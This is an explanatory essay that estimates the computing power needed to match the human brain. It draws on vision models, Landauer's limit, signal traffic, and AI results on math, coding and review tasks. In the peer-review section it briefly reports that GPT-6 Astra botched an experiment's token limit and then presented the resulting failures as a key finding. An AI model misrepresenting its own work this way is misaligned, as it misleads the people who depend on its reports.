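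Carlsmith's estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2. Given five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to, it includes the right one about 95% of the time. One person who took a similar test managed 94.9%. The program uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so it would need 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up. The estimate for the brain is then:

FLOP/s = 1e10 × extra computation for fully human-level recognition ÷ share of the brain that does this job

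Carlsmith's other two inputs are guesses that the visual cortex has 1e9 to 1e10 neurons (1 to 10% of the brain's total) and that it uses only a small part of its capacity to classify images.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Share of whole brain | Extra computation | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
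| High | 0.3% | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The 0.3% in the last row equals 1% of V1. The factor of 10 roughly allows for the eye's higher resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the program takes in 150,000 numbers. The factor of 100 comes from the computing power of a larger classifier, BiT-L, which does better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he basically made up the factor of 1,000.

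### How much of the visual cortex does this job?

The visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to a given image depends on where the mouse thinks it is in a maze. Human V1 fills in the missing stages of an interrupted motion. Kate Storrs, who studies vision, told Carlsmith that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system can do.

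Cadena's recordings give one estimate of the share of V1's work that the classifier does. Only about half of the 307 V1 neurons responded to the images reliably enough to include. In those, the images explained about 28% of the variation in spiking on average, and the classifier captured about half of that, so the share is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%. If the classifier did 7% of V1's work, and V1 holds 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons, scaling up to the whole brain by the middle factor of 100 would give about 5e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s.

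A program that predicts 7% of the variation in a brain area's activity doesn't necessarily do 7% of the area's work. There may be no correct percentage. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even the claim that the fraction is at least a millionth may not be meaningful.

### What counts as human level?

A score of 95% on one set of photographs also overstates how closely the program matches human vision. When Andrei Barbu and colleagues tested object recognition programs in 2019 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to avoid the usual biases, performance fell by 40 to 45%. A later program, BiT-L, recovered much of that loss. Tiny changes to an image can make a program mistake a school bus for an ostrich. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, as well as about 5,000 individual faces.

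In a 2018 comparison with images shown for only 200 milliseconds, networks outperformed people by over five percentage points on undistorted images, but people generally did better on altered ones.

Other vision tasks need more computation. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in an image, uses about 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Basing the estimate on EfficientDet-D7 could raise it a great deal, but the increase should be less than 300-fold because finding every object in a scene presumably uses more of the visual cortex than naming one.

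There is also a correction in the other direction, because the estimates based on spikes through synapses leave out synapses that receive no spike, whereas the figure for EfficientNet-B2 includes every multiplication by zero. The chipmaker Cerebras has said that 50 to 98% of the multiplications in such networks are wasted on zeros. Leaving them out would lower the estimate by a factor of 2 to 50.

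The range of 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s rests on so many guesses that its exact endpoints mean little. Carlsmith uses it mainly to check the estimates from synapses and spikes. To get well above 1e17 FLOP/s, you would have to believe something like EfficientNet-B2 having only a thousandth of the computing power needed to do the job of 1% of V1. That is possible but would be surprising, so the estimate is weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

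### Speech, translation and hearing

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler made similar comparisons for several other tasks. He started with a machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and asked whether each task uses a larger share of the machine or of the brain. Baidu's DeepSpeech2, which can transcribe English and Mandarin about as well as a person, needs about 1e9 FLOP/s, or one millionth of the machine. A millionth of the brain is about 100,000 neurons. Drexler assumed that recognising speech takes more than 0.1% of the brain, so matching the whole brain would take 1e12 FLOP/s or less.

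For translation, Drexler used a Google system that reportedly approached human quality and needs about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Assuming the equivalent task takes 1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain would correspond to 1e13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that machines with 1e15 FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made a comparable estimate in 2005 from a program that locates the sources of sounds using 1e11 calculations per second. He assumed that it replaced 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

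Drexler's conclusion would hold even if these shares were off by a fairly large amount. Translation would have to use less than 0.01% of the brain to imply an estimate above 1e15 FLOP/s. But the comparisons assume that the programs do everything the relevant brain tissue does. A person listening to speech also works out what it means, who is talking and what mood they are in, and a transcript contains little of this.

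The brain may also be bad at some of these tasks, as it is at multiplication. Dividing the single FLOP that a multiplication takes by the share of the brain involved would give a far too low estimate for the whole brain. Evolution didn't shape the brain to translate written sentences either, so translation may have the same problem to a lesser degree. Recognising predators and food is a fairer test, which is a reason to prefer the estimates from vision, even though the figures they rely on are no better known.

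### Newer models of the visual cortex

Models of the visual cortex have improved considerably since 2020, but they give little reason to change the estimate. They show more clearly that accuracy depends on data, and that using a larger network often improves it only a little.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) present the most general model so far of how mouse visual cortex responds to video. They trained its core on over 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze the core and fitted only the outer parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses passed 0.65, after a correction for noise. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed over an hour of recordings to reach that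 level. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although its training included only natural videos. This partly answers the worry that such networks only work on a narrow range of scenes. But a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the predictable variation unexplained.

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger networks perform better. They used recordings from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice to train models of five sizes, from about 1 million to about 300 million parameters. When the models had to predict the next second of activity from the previous second and the video, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose from 0.31 for the smallest model to 0.34 for the 80-million-parameter model. The 300-million-parameter model also scored 0.34. Adding more recordings kept improving the results,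 so they conclude that these models are limited by data rather than computing power.

Such models can't yet provide a FLOP/s figure for the brain, as a rough calculation shows. The main layers of the 80-million model have 88 million parameters and process 4,096 items to predict one second of activity in 3,072 neurons. At two FLOP per parameter per item, that is about 2e8 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e19 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The same layers in the smallest model have only 1.7 million parameters, which gives about 5e17 FLOP/s for the brain. This estimate is 50 times lower, but the smallest model's correlation is only 0.03 lower. Both estimates would fall if more neurons shared the main layers. Neither model comes close to replacing the neurons, and the recordings, taken 6 to 14 times per second, are too slow to capture the timing of individual spikes.

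Other work also suggests that networks for predicting brain activity can be smaller. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that very deep networks predicted activity in mouse visual cortex no better than shallow ones. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* found that compressed networks predicted activity in parts of the human visual cortex better than the full network they came from. These results make the highest figures from the retina networks less persuasive, because the size of a network that predicts neurons' activity well may be a poor guide to how much computation the neurons do.

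The functional method depends more on whether a network does the brain's job than on whether it resembles the brain inside, and a network can do the first without the second. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 vision models, including EfficientNet-B2. They compared the models with recordings from primate brains and with the mistakes primates make when identifying objects. As training compute increased, the match to brain activity levelled off at about 0.48, where 1 is the best possible score. The match to behaviour kept improving, and their fitted curve for it eventually approaches 1.

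The remaining gap closes very slowly on that curve, with each halving taking about 100,000 times as much training compute. Gokce and Schrimpf found that most of any extra compute should go into more training images, so the network would grow only about 30-fold per halving. By that rule, Carlsmith's highest allowance of 1,000 times the computation would halve the gap twice, leaving a quarter of it. This estimate extends the curve far beyond the models they tested. The curve also measures whether a network makes the same mistakes as a primate, which matching task performance doesn't require. Still, the estimate suggests that allowances of 100 or 1,000 are not obviously excessive.

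One common measure for comparing vision models with human brain scans can no longer separate good models from better ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, on this measure, the best models predict activity in almost every region of a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain does. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) used scans of eight people looking at the same photographs to identify response patterns that recur reliably, and found that a model can have high overall accuracy and still fail to match some of them. A network may therefore score well on the standard test for a visual area without doing everything that the area does, so its FLOP/s can't simply be taken as the computing power needed to match that area.

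## Bounds from the brain's energy use and signal traffic

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing information, so 20 watts allows only a limited number of erasures per second. The limit method uses that number to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. The bound doesn't depend on how detailed a model of a neuron must be or on what share of the visual cortex a program can replace, but it does depend on a premise that doesn't follow from physics.

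### The cost of erasing a bit

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Entropy is a measure of how many states a system could be in, and the total entropy of a system and its surroundings can't fall. The entropy that the cell loses therefore has to go into its surroundings, usually as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy this takes, a result now called Landauer's principle:

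energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so:

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules per bit

20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second

The physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that body temperature is the right temperature to use even on a cold day, because the brain has to shed its heat through the blood and skull.

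Carlsmith uses these figures, which are correct, but *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives 1.3e-21 joules per bit and a limit of 1.6e22 erasures per second. Sandberg probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm, because that gives 1.29e-21 joules and 1.55e22 erasures per second, which round to his figures. His limit is too high by a factor of 2.3, which matters little here.

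The principle is also harder to apply to a brain than this simple calculation implies. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, says that Landauer's formula covers only the special case of two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. The brain constantly takes in new information and does many computations at once. Wolpert thinks a rigorous calculation would be a large research project, but he accepts 1e22 erasures per second as a rough upper bound.

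### From erasures to FLOP/s

If the brain did ordinary computer arithmetic, each 8-bit addition would turn two 8-bit numbers into one, erasing at least 8 bits. With a limit of 7e21 bit erasures per second, the brain could then perform at most 7e21 ÷ 8, or about 9e20 FLOP/s. Digital circuits for multiplication also discard intermediate results. An efficient one erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

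Since the brain probably doesn't, the limit method needs the premise that doing the brain's work on a computer takes no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. If so, 7e21 FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith divides the premise into two claims:

- The smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
- One FLOP is enough to do the job of such an operation, on average.

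Riedel finds both plausible. Human-written software erases a lot of bits, and perception seems to require erasing them too. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons bounce off it towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce this information to a decision to dodge left or right. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, adds that computing systems generally erase about one bit per operation and don't usually do much complicated processing on a bit before discarding it.

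### Computing without erasing

In principle, however, a computer can avoid nearly all erasures. Someone who adds 58 and 23 can recover both inputs from the answer, 81, only if they also keep one of the inputs. A reversible computer uses only steps that it can undo. It saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. According to Riedel, one such method, published by Charles Bennett in 1989, makes a computation at worst two or three times slower.

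Factoring RSA-240 shows that a large computation could need very few erasures. It took 900 years of processor time, or 2.8e10 seconds. At an assumed billion operations per second, that is about 3e19 operations, and if each operation erased one bit, the processors erased 3e19 bits. But multiplying the two factors gives back the original number, so the computation as a whole loses no information, and an ideal reversible computer could do it with almost no erasures. The number of bits a machine erases therefore doesn't limit how much it can compute.

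Wolpert argues that reversible computing doesn't get around Landauer's bound, because reusing the computer means clearing everything it has stored, including the original input, and this cancels the savings. Riedel replies that for most interesting computations, the inputs and outputs are tiny compared with the intermediate results. Factoring RSA-240, for example, involves about 1,600 bits of input and output. Even the brain's sensory input would make little difference. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina takes in 36 billion bits per second. At Landauer's bound, erasing that much from both eyes would use about a hundred-billionth of the brain's 20 watts.

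The argument against reversible computing in the brain is that the hardware is very hard to build. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and engineers are far from building useful machines that efficient. A V100 uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP. Paul Christiano told Open Philanthropy that an ordinary computer can spend energy to force its parts into a known state before the next step, while a reversible one has to work with whatever state they are in.

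The brain looks poorly suited to reversible computing. Kaplan points out that it is warm, has large parts, and boosts its signals to overcome noise, which produces waste heat. It also relies on chemicals diffusing from place to place, which can't be reversed without using energy.

Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, was less sure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he allowed that some chemical reactions in cells, or the gradual changes involved in learning, might do useful work with less energy per operation than the Landauer minimum. He knew of no evidence for this or any that ruled it out. But he expected such processes to add little to the computing power needed, and he saw no sign of anything like reversible engineering in biology.

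Christiano pointed out that Landauer's principle alone can't rule out a brain whose proteins multiply large matrices directly. The principle would require the multiplications to be reversible, but reversible ones are just as useful for deep learning. Kaplan didn't think this kind of matrix was a helpful example. Christiano was making a logical point, and he considered it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than one bit per useful FLOP.

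### How far the brain runs above the minimum

Measurements of energy use also suggest that the brain is far from reversible. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) found that a neuron computes 1e8 times fewer bits per joule than the maximum possible. Simon Laughlin and colleagues had estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the minimum energy. Carlsmith's figures give a still larger multiple, since one spike in the cortex uses about 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, and each releases about 25 kT.

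| Process | Unit of work | Energy used ÷ minimum for erasing one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Protein synthesis in ribosomes (Wolpert) | one step of the computation | about 100 |
| Synapses and cells (Laughlin and colleagues) | one bit | 1e5 to 1e8 |
| Neurons in the cortex (Levy and Calvert) | one bit | 1e8 |
| V100 | one FLOP | 1e9 |
| Spike in the cortex | one spike | 9e10 |

Ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, come fairly close to the limit. Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient. Even if the brain computed as efficiently as a ribosome, its 20 watts would power only about 7e19 operations per second.

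Levy and Calvert measured how much information a neuron's output carries about its input, not the number of FLOPs needed to produce the output. Dividing 7e21 by their factor of 1e8 would therefore be a mistake, even though the result, 7e13, is well inside the range that Carlsmith got from synapses and spikes.

Levy and Calvert's energy audit is more useful for narrowing down how much power goes to computing. Carlsmith assumes that all 20 watts might, because the usual estimate is that only about 40% goes to tasks other than signalling. An early version of Levy and Calvert's paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. At the Landauer minimum, 0.1 watts would be enough for about 3e19 erasures per second, 200 times fewer than for 20 watts. However, the 0.1 watts excludes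 everything outside the cortex and any useful chemistry that the audit didn't count as computation.

A simpler argument uses the brain's ATP consumption and doesn't rely on Landauer's principle. At 25 kT per molecule, 20 watts supplies at most about 2e20 molecules per second. Christiano was very willing to bet that the brain uses at least ten molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP, which would make 2e19 FLOP/s enough. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind the most persuasive, and he concedes that they leave no particular reason to treat the Landauer minimum as the important threshold.

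### Cheap for a cell, costly for a computer

The second half of the premise, that one FLOP can do the job of one small operation in the brain, is harder to test. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating every molecule in the brain would take 1e43 FLOP/s, which is more than 1e21 FLOP for every bit the brain could erase. The premise is plausible only because most of what the molecules do doesn't affect how well the brain performs its tasks.

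Wolpert warns that the brain may perform some useful operations directly in its chemistry that would be hard to simulate in silicon. Some hardware shortcuts don't cause this problem. For example, an analogue circuit can multiply two currents with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000, but a computer can replace the analogue circuit with one FLOP. The premise would fail if the brain relied on a chemical process whose useful result a computer couldn't calculate quickly. Riedel supports the bound only if no such process is widespread, though he would find it fairly shocking if one were. Carlsmith suggests looking for a known biological system that uses less energy than the Landauer minimum to do something useful that would take a computer more than one FLOP.

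Even if the premise is true, the bound is very loose. Kaplan compares it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. At 7e21 FLOP/s, it is 70,000 times the top of the 1e13 to 1e17 range that Carlsmith estimated from synapses and spikes, so it can't narrow that range.

The energy argument does count against much higher estimates, such as the 1e25 FLOP/s needed to track the concentrations of chemicals in cells. It also counts against the view that each neuron literally performs the arithmetic of the seven-layer network, which came to 2e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, that would erase at least 1.6e22 bits per second, more than twice what 20 watts allows. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He suspects that 1e21 is already more than enough, which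 fits his credence of under 10% that the minimum is above 1e21. But he describes the method as one set of arguments among others, not as a hard physical limit.

### Estimating computation from communication

The communication method starts from the brain's signal traffic, which is easier to estimate than its computation. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can move information around. The standard test has a computer search a large random network, following every link from one point to the next. To apply the measure to the brain, AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, and counts each spike through a synapse as following one link:

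1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

AI Impacts then found that eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

This estimate is less independent of the earlier ones than it looks. The traffic figure is the number of spikes through synapses, so the method amounts to assigning 530 FLOP to each of them, while Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100 for transmission. The only new evidence is the 530 figure, which comes from the design of supercomputers.

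That number may not apply to brains. Engineers divide a machine's resources between arithmetic and moving data according to the available technology and the work they expect the machine to do. Christiano notes that graphics processors do more computation per unit of communication than traditional processors did. Energy use also affects the choice. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. Because arithmetic takes so little energy by comparison, it makes sense to put a lot of arithmetic hardware on a chip even if much of it is often idle.

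The brain is made of different materials from a computer and seems to divide its energy differently between communication and computation. Christiano says that current supercomputers use comparable amounts of energy for each, while in Levy and Calvert's audit the cortex uses 35 times as much for communication as for computation. This might mean that the brain does much less computing per signal than a supercomputer, and that the estimate is too high. It could also mean that neurons compute very efficiently, in which case the energy ratio is weak evidence about the amount of computation.

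Each point in the test network also has far fewer links than a neuron, about 32 on average compared with AI Impacts' estimate of 3,600 to 6,400. Brain connections are probably more local than random ones, which should make them easier to follow. AI Impacts expects these differences to be small, but it didn't investigate whether the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS is similar in brains.

Christiano suggested a more direct comparison with a single V100. If a neuron fires about once per second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike can carry about 10 bits, because it could have come at any of about 1,000 moments. From this and the total length of the brain's wiring, he estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second over short distances and 1e9 over long ones. A V100 moves 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3e11 to other chips. If a machine that is better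 at communication is probably also at least as good at computation, the brain's computing power would be no greater than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s.

The answer depends heavily on which resource we compare, though. Carlsmith's comparison by memory gives 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s, the combined speed of the V100s needed to store the brain's synaptic weights. A comparison by power would give only about 7e12 FLOP/s, because the brain uses a fifteenth as much power as a V100. Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these comparisons.

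### Why a low bit rate doesn't limit computation

Another argument for a low estimate is that the brain outputs very little information. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second (*Human thought runs at just 10 bits per second, say Caltech scientists*). For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and English text carries only about one bit per character because readers can often guess the next letter, so typing conveys about 10 bits per second. Sandberg mentions people who put the bandwidth of conscious thought at 40 bits per second or less and argue that this is what matters.

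But a task with a low bit rate can require a huge amount of computation, as factoring RSA-240 shows. A computer that factored it within an hour would take in and put out an average of only 0.2 bits per second. Using the same method as before, it would need about 8e15 operations per second, or nearly eight million processor cores. A different method might need fewer, but nobody could calculate how many from the bit rate.

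The same is true of more ordinary tasks. A chess player who chooses one of 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, whether the choice was random or took an hour of thought. A reader of a report on Zheng and Meister's estimate objected that people don't choose their words one at a time. Someone who ends a story with "all is well that ends well" has essentially made one choice from perhaps a few hundred familiar phrases. Counting phrases instead of words would change the bit rate, but not the computation needed to follow the conversation and see that the phrase fitted.

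## What AI systems that perform human tasks show about the minimum

If a program performs a task T on time using a machine with F FLOP/s, then m(T), the minimum computing power needed for that task, is at most F FLOP/s. This limit doesn't depend on how neurons work or what share of the brain the task uses. We only need to know how much arithmetic the program did and whether it performed the task.

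There was little evidence of this kind in 2020. Carlsmith chose the software problem and the peer review as examples before OpenAI published results for its language model GPT-3. He later added a note that GPT-3's ability to review papers was perhaps already debatable, depending on one's opinion of peer review. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and we can now estimate F directly for some tasks.

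### How much arithmetic a language model does

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This gives a rule of thumb for running a model:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The rule counts only active parameters because many models use a small part of their network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 7.4e10 FLOP per token. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, so it needs about 3.5e11 FLOP.

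The rule's main omission is attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer, and in a very long text can take more than everything else combined. DeepSeek's later models reduce this by attending to only some of the earlier tokens. For long answers, the rule's estimate can still be too low by a factor of two or more. The rule also omits the arithmetic of any other programs the model uses, such as a compiler.

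Using this rule, we can calculate how much text a model of DeepSeek's size could generate with 1e15 FLOP/s within the time limits of Carlsmith's three tasks.

| Task | Time limit | FLOP available | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software problem | one hour | 3.6e18 | 49 million |
| Putnam exam | six hours | 2.2e19 | 290 million |
| Review of a *Nature* submission | one week | 6e20 | 8 billion |

### A Putnam exam on 1e15 FLOP/s

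The Putnam exam has 12 problems, so 290 million tokens is about 24 million per problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with the best human score of 90. Mathematical experts graded its proofs and found 11 complete solutions and one with minor errors. DeepSeek built the model on a later version of DeepSeek-V3, the same size as the original, and trained it to write proofs and find mistakes in them.

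For each problem, the model first wrote 64 proofs, then checked each one 64 times. It took the 64 proofs with the best scores, paired each with eight of its checks (preferably ones that had found a fault), and wrote a new proof from each pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its checks.

Shao and colleagues don't report how many tokens this took, but we can estimate it. The first batch consists of 64 proofs and 4,096 checks, or 4,160 pieces of text. Each could be up to 128,000 tokens long. If they averaged 10,000 (a guess), the whole exam would take:

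12 problems × 4,160 texts × 10,000 tokens ≈ 500 million tokens

500 million × 7.4e10 FLOP ÷ 21,600 seconds ≈ 1.7e15 FLOP/s

That is already slightly over budget. Each later round could add 512 proofs and, if the model checked each one 64 times, 32,768 checks. If every problem went through all 16 rounds, the exam would take about 64 billion tokens, or 2.2e17 FLOP/s. The real figure should be between these two, since easy problems would have stopped early. If this guess about length is right, the result shows that roughly 2e15 to 2e17 FLOP/s is enough for 118 points, but not that 1e15 is enough.

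However, this search wasn't designed to save computation. If the texts are all about equally long, checking takes more than 98% of the arithmetic. With eight checks per proof instead of 64, the first batch would need only about 2.4e14 FLOP/s, although the score might have been lower. A single attempt at each problem, using all 128,000 tokens, would need about 5e12 FLOP/s. That is probably too little for this model, which often can't produce a rigorous proof of a hard competition problem in one attempt, but it might be enough for a better one.

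Carlsmith's task also requires a perfect score on new problems. The 2024 problems had been public for almost a year when DeepSeek published its result, so the training data could have included solutions. There is some evidence that this doesn't explain the score. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) reports that leading general-purpose models did worse on the actual 2024 problems than on 96 new problems of similar difficulty from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so any leaked solutions can't have helped those models much. DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were only a few months old.

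AI systems have since gone far beyond competition problems. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The older and weaker DeepSeek model is still more useful for estimating computing power, because its size is public.

### Programming and peer review in late 2026

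AI systems can now solve many software problems of the kind Carlsmith had in mind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, up from 56.3% for the previous version. An Anthropic engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 copies of it ran continuously for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and an installer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a smaller test, in which the blogger asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console. Apparently no public instructions existed, so the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, then wrote six games that worked on the first try.

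Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, so we can't calculate its FLOP/s. The model's price gives a rough upper limit, provided Anthropic isn't selling at a loss. A million tokens of output cost $40. Suppose a dollar buys 5e18 FLOP, about five times what it bought on rented chips in 2023. Then $40 buys 2e20 FLOP, or 2e14 per token. If one copy writes 50 tokens per second (also a guess), it uses at most 1e16 FLOP/s. The true figure is probably much lower, because the price includes a profit and chips rarely run at full capacity.

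A thousand copies could use up to 1e19 FLOP/s at that rate, but they worked much faster than a person. If one programmer would have needed two years to write the operating system, the same computation spread over that time would average about 1e17 FLOP/s.

Peer review is harder to assess because there is no answer key. DeepSeekMath-V2 can do part of the job: it finds errors in proofs without seeing a correct solution. In the last two rounds of its training, automatic checks that agreed well with expert judgement replaced human graders entirely. But a reviewer for *Nature* also has to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and AI systems can still be bad at this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the sort of mistake a reviewer should catch. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of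 the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

This is only indirect evidence, and an average reviewer is not a very high standard. If a model of DeepSeek's size could meet it, the task would need very little computing power. Reading a 20,000-token paper and writing 100,000 tokens of notes and comments would take about 9e15 FLOP. A V100 could do that much arithmetic in 90 seconds. Spread over the week that Carlsmith allows, that is 1.5e10 FLOP/s, though the machine would still need about 671 gigabytes of memory to store the parameters at one byte each.

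### Tasks that AI systems still fail

A sufficient computing budget has to cover every task the brain can perform, so even a long list of AI successes doesn't show that a budget is large enough. The list also still has obvious gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met this standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

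In the October version of the test, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The score is the share of grading criteria a piece of work meets, so it doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on tasks that need judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it had plenty of examples to work from but still produced a cluttered chart.

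The result slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch dropped a task from the test that Fable 5.1 could already do. The model can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, no model will ever pass many of the remaining tasks, however good the models get.

There are similar gaps in AI research and robot control. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it can't. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score but well short of a perfect one. This shortfall matters for estimating the minimum because the task that needs the most computing power could well be a physical one.

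These failures mean we have no working system that would set an upper limit on the minimum computing power those tasks need. As with the simulated worm, none of them shows that there was too little computing power.

Learning is also one of the tasks. A new employee may be of little use in the first week and very good at the job after six months. A model with fixed parameters can take notes and reread them, but this may not fully replace what the employee learned. If a program has to learn during those six months, the arithmetic it uses to learn counts towards the computing budget, unlike training done before the task began.

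That doesn't necessarily make the budget larger. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a computer performs about 1.6e22 FLOP in six months. Training on a token takes perhaps two to three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, so a model with 37 billion active parameters could train on about 70 to 110 billion tokens in that time. An employee who took in 50,000 words every day for six months would get through only about 12 million tokens, so the computer could go over the same material thousands of times. Current systems seem to lack a method that learns as much as a person does from so little material, and nobody knows how much arithmetic such a method would need.

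### How fast the requirement is falling

The computing power needed for a given level of performance falls as people find better methods. However, m(T) includes only the computing power needed to run a system, and some widely cited efficiency gains are for training. For example, OpenAI's research on image classifiers found that the computation needed to train one to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. The computation needed to run the classifiers didn't necessarily fall at the same rate.

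The clearest recent trend in running costs is the falling price of a given level of AI performance. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises Epoch research which found that this price is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Prices can fall because systems need less computation, but also because chips get cheaper, companies use them more fully, or competition cuts into profits. A tenfold fall in price could therefore come with a much smaller fall in FLOP.

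The sizes of individual models are a more direct measure, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The DeepSeek model is far more capable than GPT-3 and needs about a fifth as many FLOP per token, so it needs about a fifth of the computation for a task that both can do with answers of the same length. On harder tasks, however, newer systems often write much more before they answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 can use up to 128,000 tokens on one proof and then write thousands more texts to check and improve it, so its total computation per problem can be enormous even though it needs little per token.

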